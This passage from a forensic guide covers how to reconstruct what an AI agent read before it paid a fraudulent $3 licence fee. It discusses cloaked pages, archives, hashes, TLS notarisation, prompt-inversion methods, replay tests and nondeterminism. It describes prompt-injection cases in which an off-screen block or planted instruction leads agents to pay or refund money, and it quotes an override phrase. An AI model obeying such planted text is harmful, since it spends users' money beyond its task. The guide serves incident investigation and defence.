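A site is most likely to treat the investigator's request like the agent's if the same service makes it. If the agent used Anthropic's fetch tool, the investigator can call that tool with the page's address. The request then comes from the provider's network, with the real user-agent string, TLS fingerprint and any signature. If a request that only imitates the tool's gets a different page, the site is checking for impostors, which few legitimate documentation sites would need to do.

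The researchers who studied search engines took the same approach where they could. Wang and colleagues sent requests through Google Translate so that they came from Google's addresses, and Duan and colleagues built their system so that it could do the same. Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, sent some requests through the company's internal network.

A request from the same network may still get a different page from the one the agent received. One of the ten cloaking programs made an exception for Google Translate, on the assumption that a translation request probably came from a person. The investigator should therefore use the same tool as the agent, not another product from the same company.

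The tool may return a stored copy, so the investigator has to check the retrieval time or turn off the cache. It also usually returns extracted text, without the HTML and headers that would show whether people could see the demand. A successful imitation can supply the HTML and headers, so both methods are worth trying.

If the agent worked inside the user's browser, the investigator should fetch the page again on the user's computer, with the same browser profile. They should copy the profile first, because a new visit may change the cookies that the site uses to recognise the visitor.

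### The first hours after an incident

The order of the work matters, because some evidence expires and some requests can be made only once.

1. **Stop the agent, but do not restart it.** Copy its files and ask the provider to keep its records. A restart can delete logs.
2. **Take the exact address from the log**, including everything after a question mark, along with the request headers and the software versions. A slightly different address may lead to a different page.
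3. **Ask the same fetch tool for the page with its cache on.** It may still hold the copy that the agent read, though perhaps for only half an hour. Save the tool's actual output, not the model's description of it.
4. **Ask again with the cache off**, if the tool allows it. This should be the first request that the investigator knowingly sends to the site, in case the site treats repeat visitors differently. If the test involves a whole agent, give it no real money or passwords, or it may pay another $3.
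5. **Make at least four requests of each kind in random order**, within a few minutes, from several addresses that have not visited the site before. Save every response in full, with its headers and the time. Keep error pages and "checking your browser" screens, but leave them out of the comparison.
6. **Repeat the requests with an unrelated program.** Lane recommends this after the mistake with curl. If two programs with the same user-agent string get different answers, the difference may come from the programs and not from the site's policy on AI.
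7. **Change one signal at a time.** If the agent copies contain the demand, send the agent's user-agent string from a home connection, then a browser's string from the provider's type of network, and so on. This can show which signal the site checks, and therefore whether it would have recognised the agent on Tuesday.
8. **Come back later.** Repeat the comparison that evening, at 14:02 the next day and on the following Tuesday, in case the page depends on the hour or the day.

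If there is time for only one request, it should use the cache, because the stored copy may disappear before the live site does.

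## Copies held by others, and proof that a record is genuine

If the fraudster removed the $3 demand before the investigator's first request, fetching the page again will not recover it, but someone else may have recorded the page around Tuesday. Most such records began with a request to the site. Such a record is direct evidence only of what the server sent to that visitor, so the investigator needs to know who made the request, when, and with what kind of program.

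### Who else may have a record

| Source | Who made the request | When | Kind of client | What it can attest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site's access log | Any visitor, perhaps the agent itself | To the second | Whatever the visitor called itself | That a request arrived, and often the size of the response |
| Site's edit history | Nobody | Time of each edit | None | The text the owner stored, not what the server sent |
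| Delivery network | Any visitor, perhaps the agent itself | To the second | The network's own classification | The request, and sometimes a stored copy of the response |
| Public web archive | The archive's crawler | Date of capture | Crawler or automated browser | The response the archive received |
| Common Crawl | Its crawler | Some time in a monthly crawl | Crawler | The HTML that the crawler received |
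| Page-scanning service | The service, after someone submits a link | Time of the scan | Automated browser | The rendered page, usually with a picture |
| Search snippet | The search engine's crawler | Often unknown | Crawler | A sentence or two of what the crawler received |

An access log rarely contains a page's text, but the sizes can help. If the response at 14:02 on Tuesday was 41,208 bytes and the harmless page is 38,500, then either the page has changed or the server sends visitors different versions. (Compression also affects the size, so the investigator should compare like with like.)

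The owner's log can lack any record of the agent's visit. Many sites use a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which keeps copies of pages and answers visitors on the site's behalf. When the network answers a request from its own copy, the request never reaches the site's server. The investigator should therefore also ask for the network's log and ask whether the network altered the response, as Cloudflare does when it redirects training crawlers.

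An edit history can show that the owner's page contained no price on Tuesday, but not that the server sent the page unaltered. Attackers who had broken into the server could have added the demand as it sent the page, without changing the edit history.

Search snippets sometimes outlast the text they came from. If a snippet still mentions a $3 licence key on Wednesday, the search engine's crawler probably received the demand at some point, and the agent may have read the same snippet when it searched. A scan records the exact time and a picture of the page, but fraudsters know the scanning services well, and the fake ChatGPT app site described earlier showed URLScan a harmless page.

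In October 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues) rebuilt part of some AI agents' web activity from public records, but could not rule out further activity because some records were gone.

### What a stored crawl can reveal

Such an archive can be searched for planted instructions, as Google did with Common Crawl. Google first searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

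Common Crawl keeps each month's pages, so Google could run the same search on several months' worth and measure a trend, which nobody can do afterwards on the live web. The archive also stores the HTML source alongside the plain text, so a search can include comments and hidden elements.

The crawler skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. The pages it collects are mostly static, so text that a script adds to a page may be missing. It also misses any scam page that goes up and comes down between two crawls. Google reported the 32% rise in malicious instructions without giving the number of cases, and part of the rise could come from changes in which pages the crawler visited.

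The phrase search would also miss a planted instruction that uses different wording. The licence-key page presented its fee as the fix for a software error, which can be done without a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". This matters less to an investigator than to Google, because an investigator knows the page's address and can look it up directly.

### Archives that receive a different page, or none

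The best-known public archive is the Wayback Machine, which has collected web pages since 1996. The Internet Archive, the nonprofit that runs it, cites a Pew Research Center study in which 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. By the Internet Archive's own analysis, the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the pages that had otherwise vanished. An investigator therefore can't count on finding a copy of an obscure page, let alone the version from a particular day.

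An archived copy can mislead even if it was made the same day the AI system read the page, because a site that shows different visitors different pages (cloaking) may have sent the archive's crawler a harmless version. How often this happens is unclear. Sites' refusals to be crawled, such as Time's refusal of Common Crawl's crawler, are easier to document.

In 2026 many news publishers restricted the Internet Archive's access too. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes The New York Times as confirming that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the newspaper used technical measures beyond robots.txt. The Guardian kept its landing pages in the Wayback Machine but limited access to the rest. By May more than 340 local news outlets were also limiting the Archive's access, including papers owned by McClatchy,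 Advance Local and Tribune Publishing (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*).

The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive, although none had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this had happened. The blocking changes little for software documentation, but it matters a good deal if a chatbot has repeated a false claim from a news article that the newspaper later corrected.

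Even a page that the archive holds may be hard to reach. In September 2026 the Internet Archive apologised to users because its defences against heavy automated traffic sometimes blocked real people (*An Update on Wayback Machine Access*, 2026). An investigator can't tell from a "too many requests" error whether a copy exists.

### Archived pages with parts from different dates

An archived page usually consists of many files, and the archive may have collected them at different times. *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Composite Mementos* (Ainsworth, 2015) describes a weather page from 9 December 2004. The text reports light drizzle, but the radar image beside it shows no clouds. The archive had captured the image nine months after the text, and nothing on the displayed page indicated this.

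The method for detecting such mismatches comes from Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*. It compares the capture dates of the page and of each file in it, and uses the date on which the file last changed, if the server gave one. Suppose an archive captured the HTML of the licence-key page on Tuesday, and the page also needs a script:

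| Archive captured the script | Script last changed | Was this the script on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|
| After Tuesday | Before Tuesday | Yes |
| Before Tuesday | Before its capture | Possibly |
| After Tuesday | Unknown | Probably not |
| After Tuesday | After Tuesday | No |

Ainsworth applied this to 82,425 archived pages, using copies from 15 archives. The pages needed about 1.6 million embedded files, and the archives had 82% of them. Only 38.7% of the pages were coherent, meaning that their parts had existed at the same time, and only 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Filling the gaps with files from other archives made the pages slightly more complete but less coherent.

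These figures are more alarming for an investigator who wants to know how a page looked than for one who wants only its text. The average page had about 20 embedded files, and one misdated image among them was enough to make the page fail. If the $3 demand is in the HTML, the capture date of the HTML applies to it. If a script wrote the demand or fetched it from elsewhere, as with the headlines on the archived CNN pages that showed the wrong year's news, the investigator also needs the capture dates of the script and anything it fetched.

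### Integrity, authenticity and completeness

If the investigator finds a good copy and takes it to the bank, the bank may have three separate doubts about it: whether anyone has altered it since its creation (*integrity*), whether it comes from the stated source (*authenticity*), and whether anything is missing (*completeness*).

In the following example, the agent opened three pages on the documentation site on Tuesday, and the company presents a record of what the site sent:

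| Record | Integrity | Authenticity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages that an employee typed from memory, in a file nobody has touched since | Yes | No | No |
| Two responses from the site, in which somebody later changed "$3" to "$30" | No | Yes | No |
| All three pages, but from a copycat site, and with the spelling corrected | No | No | Yes |

Cryptographic checks usually test integrity and authenticity together, and would reject the altered responses. Without such a check, the difference between integrity and authenticity matters because a record can come from a real source and still be false.

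This happened at archive.today, a service unrelated to the Internet Archive. English Wikipedia had linked to its copies almost 700,000 times. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that the site's operator, who was in a dispute with a blogger, had replaced a name in some stored pages with the blogger's. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the editors then agreed to remove the links. Readers had no way to check whether other pages had also been changed.

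### Hashes and append-only logs

A hash, the short value that changes if anyone changes the data, can protect a record's integrity, provided that somebody else keeps it:

1. On Tuesday the agent's software saves the web response and computes its hash.
2. The operator sends the hash to an outside party, who notes the time.
3. A month later the bank computes the hash of the file it has received and compares it with the outside party's value.

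If the two hashes match, the file is the one that existed on Tuesday. If the operator had kept both the file and the hash, it could have edited the file and computed a new hash.

An append-only log extends this to a whole series of records. Each new hash covers the new record *r* and the previous hash:

*h*₁ = H(*r*₁), and *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Changing the second record changes *h*₂, which changes *h*₃ and every hash after it. An outside party who holds only *h*₅₀ can therefore detect any change, removal or reordering among the first 50 records.

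An operator that hands over its latest hash every midnight could still alter Tuesday's 14:02 record on Tuesday evening without detection. But nobody had a reason to alter it until the bookkeeper asked about the payment on Wednesday, and by then a change would have been detectable.

To check one record in a simple chain, the bank also needs the later records. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, remains. Proving that a record belongs to a tree of *n* records takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million records. *TessPay* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, would combine the evidence of each finished task in such a tree and put the root on a blockchain, where anyone could check it.

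None of this proves that a record was true when it entered the log. If the operator's software saved the wrong page, the log will preserve the wrong page. An operator can also leave a fetch out before it reaches the log, and the chain will look unbroken. The operator can also keep two logs and show a different one to each party, who won't detect this unless they compare hashes. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, similarly concludes that the signed logs in its prototype add almost no overhead and make auditing possible, but do not prove that the work was correct.

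### Why a recorded session is not proof

Most web pages travel over TLS, the encryption protocol behind the "s" in https. TLS lets a client, such as a browser, check that a page came from the server, but it doesn't let the client prove this to anyone else. When the client connects, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys. The server then attaches a checksum, computed with a shared key, to each piece of the page. If the client recomputes the checksum and it matches, the piece must have come from the server, because only the two of them have the key and the client did not write the piece itself.

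Correct checksums don't prove to the bank that a recording of an encrypted session is genuine. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a client can change the data afterwards and compute a new, valid checksum. A company that wanted a refund could record its encrypted session with the documentation site, insert a demand for $3, and give the bank a recording in which every checksum is correct. A genuine recording can show that a connection took place, because the server signs part of the opening exchange, but the server does not sign the page. HAR and WARC files give even less protection, since anyone can edit their text.

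### Notarised sessions

TLSNotary is a protocol that prevents this forgery by taking sole control of the keys away from the client. It works as follows:

1. The client and a notary together act as one client towards the server. They use secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their secrets, so neither holds the full key.
2. The server sees what looks like an ordinary connection and sends the page. The client can read it. The notary sees only encrypted data, the time, and the lengths of the messages.
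3. The notary signs a commitment, a value that fixes the content of the session without revealing it.
4. The client shows the page to the bank, which checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

If the agent had fetched the licence-key page this way on Tuesday, the company could prove that the site sent the demand. Nobody can notarise a session after it has ended, but an investigator can notarise a re-fetch on Wednesday, so the bank doesn't have to take the investigator's word for what the site returned then. A site that cloaks might detect a notarised fetch, because the protocol uses its own TLS software and its timing can be unusual.

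The bank still has to trust that the notary did not collude with the client. It can ask for signatures from several notaries, as TLSNotary's *Introduction* suggests. The client also chooses which parts of the session to reveal, and could notarise ten visits and present one. Notarisation therefore supports the integrity and authenticity of the text the bank sees, but not the completeness of the record. It also does not cover what the fetch tool did with the page before the model received it.

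*10+ Years of TLSNotary* (2025), the project's own history, traces the idea to an April 2013 forum post about proving bank transfers in Bitcoin trades. The first version stopped working when websites moved to TLS 1.2, and developers rebuilt it from 2022 onwards with support from the Ethereum Foundation. It still does not support TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. At least six other projects now use TLS to prove where web data came from.

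One obstacle is the amount of data the client must upload. The project expected its 2025 upgrade to require about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 KB for each kilobyte received. A 1 KB request with a 41 KB response would need an upload of about 37 MB, some 900 times the size of the response. Researchers are working on more efficient methods, such as the one in *Lightweight Authentication of Web Data via Garble-Then-Prove* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

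In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested TLSNotary on agents' calls to commercial language models. The first notarised call took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct one. By the 32nd call in a conversation, notarised calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, because each call repeats everything before it. The tests did not include web pages, which are often larger. The public notary they used accepted at most 16 KB of downloaded data per session, too little for the 41 KB page, though the researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB.

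For public pages, a faster option is to route the request through a proxy that runs in a protected part of a processor and certifies what passed through it. This added at most about 20% to the time in the same tests. The proxy handles the unencrypted text, which hardly matters for public documentation, but the bank must trust the hardware and its maker. For AI agents, both methods still seem to be mostly prototypes and proposals.

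### Signed responses and signed requests

The simplest solution would be for the website to sign its pages, which the Signed HTTP Exchange standard allows. Google's *Optimizing LCP using Signed Exchanges* describes the result as a file containing the page's address, headers and body, all covered by a signature that anyone can check. Investigators could verify such a file wherever it was stored, even in an untrustworthy archive.

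Few sites adopted signed HTTP exchanges. In July 2026, Google Trust Services announced that it would stop issuing certificates for them on September 30, because the standard was not widely used and nobody was developing it further (*Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026*, 2026). Wider adoption would have helped mainly with honest sites, since a fraudster has no reason to sign pages that could be used as evidence.

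Support for signed requests is growing. The draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), whose authors work at Cloudflare and Google, lets a crawler or agent sign each request with a private key and publish the matching public key at a web address. A site can then confirm that a request came from a holder of the private key. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests.

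Such a signature covers only the request. If a site's owner has kept the signed request from 14:02 on Tuesday, it is good evidence that the agent's provider contacted the site live, but it is no evidence of what the server sent back. The site can produce a TLS checksum itself, but it cannot produce this signature because it has only the public key.

However, the site can reuse a signature. The draft requires a signature to cover the site's name but not the particular page, and recommends that it expire within 24 hours. Until it expires, a signature that covers only what the draft requires is valid for every page on the site. A dishonest site owner could copy it from a request for the home page into an invented log entry for the licence-key page. The investigator should check which parts of the request the signature covers, and save the public key promptly, since providers replace their keys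 and remove the old ones.

Most web requests carry no signature, and from an unsigned request a site learns nothing about whether a person or a program sent it.

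## Inferring missing input and testing a reconstruction

When every search for a copy fails, the investigator may have nothing from Tuesday except what the agent itself wrote. Suppose only this message to the developer survives (like the incident, it is constructed):

> The program failed with a MissingLicenseKeyException because requests-secure-v2 needs a licence key. I bought one for $3 and added it to the settings. Source: the library's documentation.

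The explanation for the crash reads like a summary of the fraudulent page, but a model that had never opened the page could have made up the same explanation.

### Clues in the output

How much a detail proves depends on a ratio:

P(agent writes the detail | it read the page) / P(agent writes the detail | it did not)

If the ratio is close to 1, the detail provides almost no evidence. The $3 is a weak clue because a model inventing a licence fee might well choose a small round sum. The error's name isn't much better, since a programmer would probably choose a similar name.

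The fraudster's wallet address would be far stronger evidence. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, so a model has practically no chance of guessing it. If the address had appeared in the agent's message, it would have to have come from the agent's input or the model's training data. It still wouldn't identify the page, because a fraudster can use the same wallet on many sites.

An investigator can estimate the ratio's denominator by giving the same model the same task without the page. If a $3 key appears in none of the outputs from 100 runs, the true rate is probably below 3%, because a 3% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

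A long quotation that matches a candidate page word for word is good evidence that the system read the page, if the page is obscure. The evidence is weaker for famous text, which a model may have memorised in training. Models also put quotation marks around sentences that nobody wrote, so a quotation with no known source may be invented.

Copied errors can be more revealing than correct facts, because two texts can agree on a fact without any copying. If the agent wrote a misspelled setting into the program and an archived page has the same misspelling, the agent probably read that page or one derived from it. An outdated figure may indicate which version of the page the agent read. But a model can also make a common spelling mistake on its own or reproduce an old figure from its training data.

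Citations are incomplete evidence of what a model read. A citation gives a page's address but not its version, and a model can cite a search result that it never opened. It can also attach a suitable source to information it already had. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that distinguishes whether a cited page supports a statement from whether the model relied on it.

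Some systems also save reasoning text, which the model writes before it answers or acts. This text may repeat phrases from the input and so provide good leads, but it can leave out things that influenced the model. Yun and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, among other papers, on this point. If the reasoning text never mentions a licence page, that is poor evidence that the agent didn't read one.

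Researchers have also trained models to infer a prompt from the response it produced. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, write a continuation from every token in its vocabulary. They reversed these texts and trained a second model on them, so that it learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After training it further on 400 real prompts, they tested whether it could recover 100 others, each about 25 to 30 tokens long, from one response per prompt.

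They report an exact-match rate of 65%, or 17% when the responses came from Llama 2, a model from another family. The rate may count individual tokens. It can't be the share of prompts recovered whole, because each of those would have scored 100% on token F1, a measure of word overlap, and the average F1 would have been at least 65%. The reported average was 63.6%.

In the sufficient record described earlier, the model input had 9,412 tokens, over 300 times as many as these prompts. A three-sentence message doesn't contain enough information to recover that input. Suhail and colleagues add that many different prompts produce similar responses, so even a recovered prompt that reproduces the message may not be the original.

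### Probabilities and activations

Before producing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities don't appear in its answer. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that they retain information about much earlier text. When the researchers replaced one word of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, the probabilities for a token much later in the passage still changed slightly.

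They then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B produces for a single next token. The second model exactly recovered 27% of prompts that had at most 64 tokens and resembled those in its training data. On a separate set of programming prompts, it recovered 10.5%.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed prompts using the probabilities from up to 64 steps of the response, because some parts of a prompt may affect only later words. This method recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, up from 23% with the earlier method, and about a third of prompts to Llama 3 Instruct. The paper also showed that a few thousand probabilities per step contain nearly all the information in the full set.

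Both papers are about attackers who want to steal a hidden prompt that a service is still using. Such an attacker can query the service repeatedly and work out probabilities that it doesn't openly return. An investigator can't do this because the input from the incident is gone. The investigator would need probabilities that somebody saved at the time, and few operators have a reason to save them. In the experiments by Nazir and colleagues, storing the probabilities from 16 steps for each of two million prompts took more than 500 GB even after compression. That is about 250 KB per prompt, far more than the text of a short prompt.

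The other trace is the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token on the way to those probabilities. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in models of the usual design, two different inputs almost never produce the same activations at the last token. For two inputs *s* and *s*′, let *h*(*θ*) be the squared distance between their activations when the model's parameters are *θ*. The proof has three steps:

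1. *h* is a very smooth kind of function (real-analytic). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values so thin that a random choice lands in it with probability zero.
2. For some parameter values *h* is not zero, so it isn't zero everywhere.
3. Training starts from random values, which miss the thin set, and ordinary training steps do not move the parameters into it.

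In about five billion comparisons between real inputs, they found no two with the same activations.

Their algorithm, SipIt, uses this to recover an input one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the input was "a b". The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so the algorithm tries all three tokens and finds that "a" reproduces the stored numbers. At the second position it tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and "a b" matches. An input of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* takes at most *T* × *V* trials, and the algorithm saves time by trying promising tokens first.

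SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered all 50 test prompts of 10 tokens from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, in about nine minutes each. At the Llama rate, an input of 9,412 tokens would take about six days on one graphics processor.

| Surviving trace | What the investigator also needs | Exact recovery | Test prompts |
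|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Many queries to the same model, for training | 65%, possibly of tokens | 25 to 30 tokens |
| Probabilities for one token | A second model trained for the purpose | 27% (Llama 2 7B) | Up to 64 tokens |
| Probabilities for up to 64 tokens | A second model trained for the purpose | 51% (Llama 2 Chat) | Short instructions |
| Activations at every position | The exact model, with its parameters | 100% | 10 or 20 tokens |

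In theory, the activations at the last position are enough to identify the whole input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the input from them to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as computational, since only one input fits the full set of activations.

Activations would be excellent evidence because they reveal the model's input itself, not just a page that may have contributed to it. But Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, which take up about 8 KB, roughly 2,000 times as much as the token's text. An operator willing to store them could have stored the text too with almost no extra space. Recovering input from activations is therefore useful mainly in unusual cases, such as when police seize a computer with the model still running, or when an operator deleted its users' text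 but overlooked the activations.

### Running the agent again

Investigators more often have a candidate for the input, such as an archived copy of the page. They can test it by re-running the same model on that input and seeing whether it acts the same way. The re-run should take place in a sealed environment with no access to real money.

If the AI system pays again, the investigator replaces the suspect passage with harmless text of about the same length and repeats the test. Deleting the passage would also shorten the input, which could affect the result.

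Suppose the investigator runs each version 20 times (the counts are invented):

| Candidate input | Runs that ended in payment | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Page with the off-screen block | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| Same page with harmless text in its place | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |

If the block made no difference, the 15 payments would be scattered at random over the 40 runs, and at least 14 of them would fall in the first group only about once in 51,000 times. With four runs of each version, and two payments in the first group and none in the second, chance would produce a difference that large in the same direction 21% of the time.

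Real tests can be less informative than this. Yun and colleagues tried a removal test in an earlier experiment, but only one case qualified. They ran the agent twice with the original input and twice with the suspect passage removed, and it did not repeat the harmful act in any of the four runs, so they could not conclude anything about the passage.

The investigator also has to choose which step to restart the agent from. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund, and then makes a tool call to carry out that decision. Shah's software restarts the agent from each step many times and compares how often the bad outcome recurs.

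Restarting from an early step also makes the agent redo every later step, so even an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. He tested the method on artificial examples with known causes, and it found the right step.

Restoring the agent's earlier state can go wrong without any visible sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment at 24 points. Its tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. When they restored each point five times with the same random seed, the five copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in the 5% condition and 20 of the 24 in the 20% condition.

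The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so the copies did not continue from the same point as the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. A fixed script chose the actions in this test, with no language model involved, but the same problem could affect agents, so five re-runs that agree with each other may all differ from Tuesday's run in the same way.

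Long inputs also make it impractical to test the removal of every passage. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses small models to rank the steps in an agent's record by how likely each is to be the source of a given action. The full system picked the right step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model tested. That is too unreliable for a finding, but the ranking could produce a shortlist, since the correct step was among the top five in 81% to 87% of cases, depending on the small model. Like AttnTrace, the system needs a complete record.

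### Why identical runs can differ

Hosted models often give different answers to the same input, even at a temperature of zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one.

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

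The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers for each request, so an agent's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

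When Thinking Machines made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

Hardware can also affect a model's answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of processors and the batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, almost eliminated the differences.

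Few providers are likely to change their servers for an investigator. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute and reduces the differences between outputs produced at different levels of numerical precision, but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

At higher temperatures, a fixed random seed should make runs repeatable. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model at temperature 1.0 with the same seed, none of the four answers they could compare matched, but all 34 matched on a server they controlled. The hosted service may have ignored the seed.

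If two tokens were almost equally likely when the agent decided to pay, the same input could lead to a payment in one run and a question to the developer in another, so the investigator needs to count the results of many runs.

### What a re-run proves

If the agent pays again, the candidate is sufficient to produce the payment under the test conditions, but it may not be the input from Tuesday. An investigator could write a different page with a $3 licence fee, and the agent might pay that too. The removal test shows that the off-screen block made the difference within the candidate, but this isn't evidence that the agent received the candidate.

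Re-runs can help the investigator choose between candidates. Suppose the agent pays in 14 of 20 runs when given the archived page, but in 2 of 20 when given a note from its memory instead. These results favour the page by about 7 to 1. If the other evidence had made the note ten times as likely as the page, the note would still be slightly more likely, at 10 to 7. The comparison also leaves out any explanation the investigator hasn't thought of.

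If the agent doesn't pay again, the candidate may still be right. If the true input leads to a payment one time in ten, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 runs will produce no payment. The re-run may also lack something that mattered on Tuesday, such as an earlier search result, or use a newer version of the model. Failing to reproduce the payment is good evidence against a candidate only if the rest of the input is complete, the model is the same, and the number of runs is large.

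### Right answers without evidence

Yun and colleagues tested whether AI models used as forensic assistants can distinguish what a record supports from what is merely likely. They used saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the researchers had asked the agent to list the inputs it was relying on, using short identifiers such as "in-3". They used a fixed rule to select 64 cases, each with one action and one value, such as the account number for a payment.

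Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the records. One question was which earlier records both contained the value and appeared in the agent's list. The correct answer is the set

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}

where *H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* is the agent's list of identifiers, and *m* is a table linking each identifier to a record. The researchers sometimes withheld this table.

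In one case, the agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3". The table showed that "in-3" was the bill. Without the table, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient, because "in-3" could have been another document even though the bill was the only earlier record that contained the number. Sonnet named the bill both with and without the table.

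The scoring kept two questions apart: whether an answer matched the complete record, and whether the evidence supplied to the reader justified it. In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on the table:

| Reader | Justified "cannot tell" | Supported answer | Unsupported claim | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, links withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, links supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
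| Luna, links withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, links supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

(Luna's two remaining answers with the links were wrong in other ways.)

Sonnet often guessed correctly without the links, so a test of accuracy alone would show little benefit from supplying them. Over all 64 cases, its answers matched the complete record 46 times without the links and 49 times with them. But the number of answers that the evidence justified rose from 26 to 49.

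Checking one model's answer against a second model's was not a safeguard, because without the links both gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up identifiers in the table answered all 64 cases correctly, including those where the correct answer was "cannot tell".

The study covers one simulated bank and 13 kinds of task. The researchers removed the links themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often real logs lack them. It also didn't test human investigators. Even a supported answer establishes only what the agent cited, not why it made the payment.

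### Grading the findings about the $3

The study's scoring suggests three grades for an investigator's statements. A *supported finding* is one that someone else could check from the evidence in the file. A *correct guess* is true, but the evidence in the file isn't enough to show it. A *justified "cannot tell"* is the right answer when the evidence in the file isn't enough to answer the question.

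| Evidence in the file | Statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Model input from just before the payment, including the demand | The agent had received the demand when it paid | Supported finding |
| Only the agent's message | The agent had read the fraudulent page | Correct guess, if true |
| Only the agent's message | The source of the $3 fee is unknown | Justified "cannot tell" |
| The 40 re-runs | The off-screen block can lead this agent to pay | Supported finding |
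| The 40 re-runs | The off-screen block caused Tuesday's payment | Correct guess, if true |

The words "if true" are necessary because the investigator can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one without further evidence. The investigator can often narrow a statement until the file supports it. If the agent's message had contained the fraudster's wallet address, it would still be a guess that the agent read the licence-key page, but the file would support the finding that the agent had access to the address, from its input or its training. That finding would be enough to justify searching for other pages with the address.

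New evidence can change a statement's grade even when its wording stays the same. Suppose the agent cited "source 2" and the investigator assumed this was the fraudulent page. If the operator later finds the numbered list of sources and the fraudulent page is second, the assumption becomes a supported finding about what the agent cited.

By then, "cannot tell" would be a mistake. Sonnet and Luna also answered "cannot tell" when the evidence was sufficient, in 21 of their 58 wrong answers with the links supplied.
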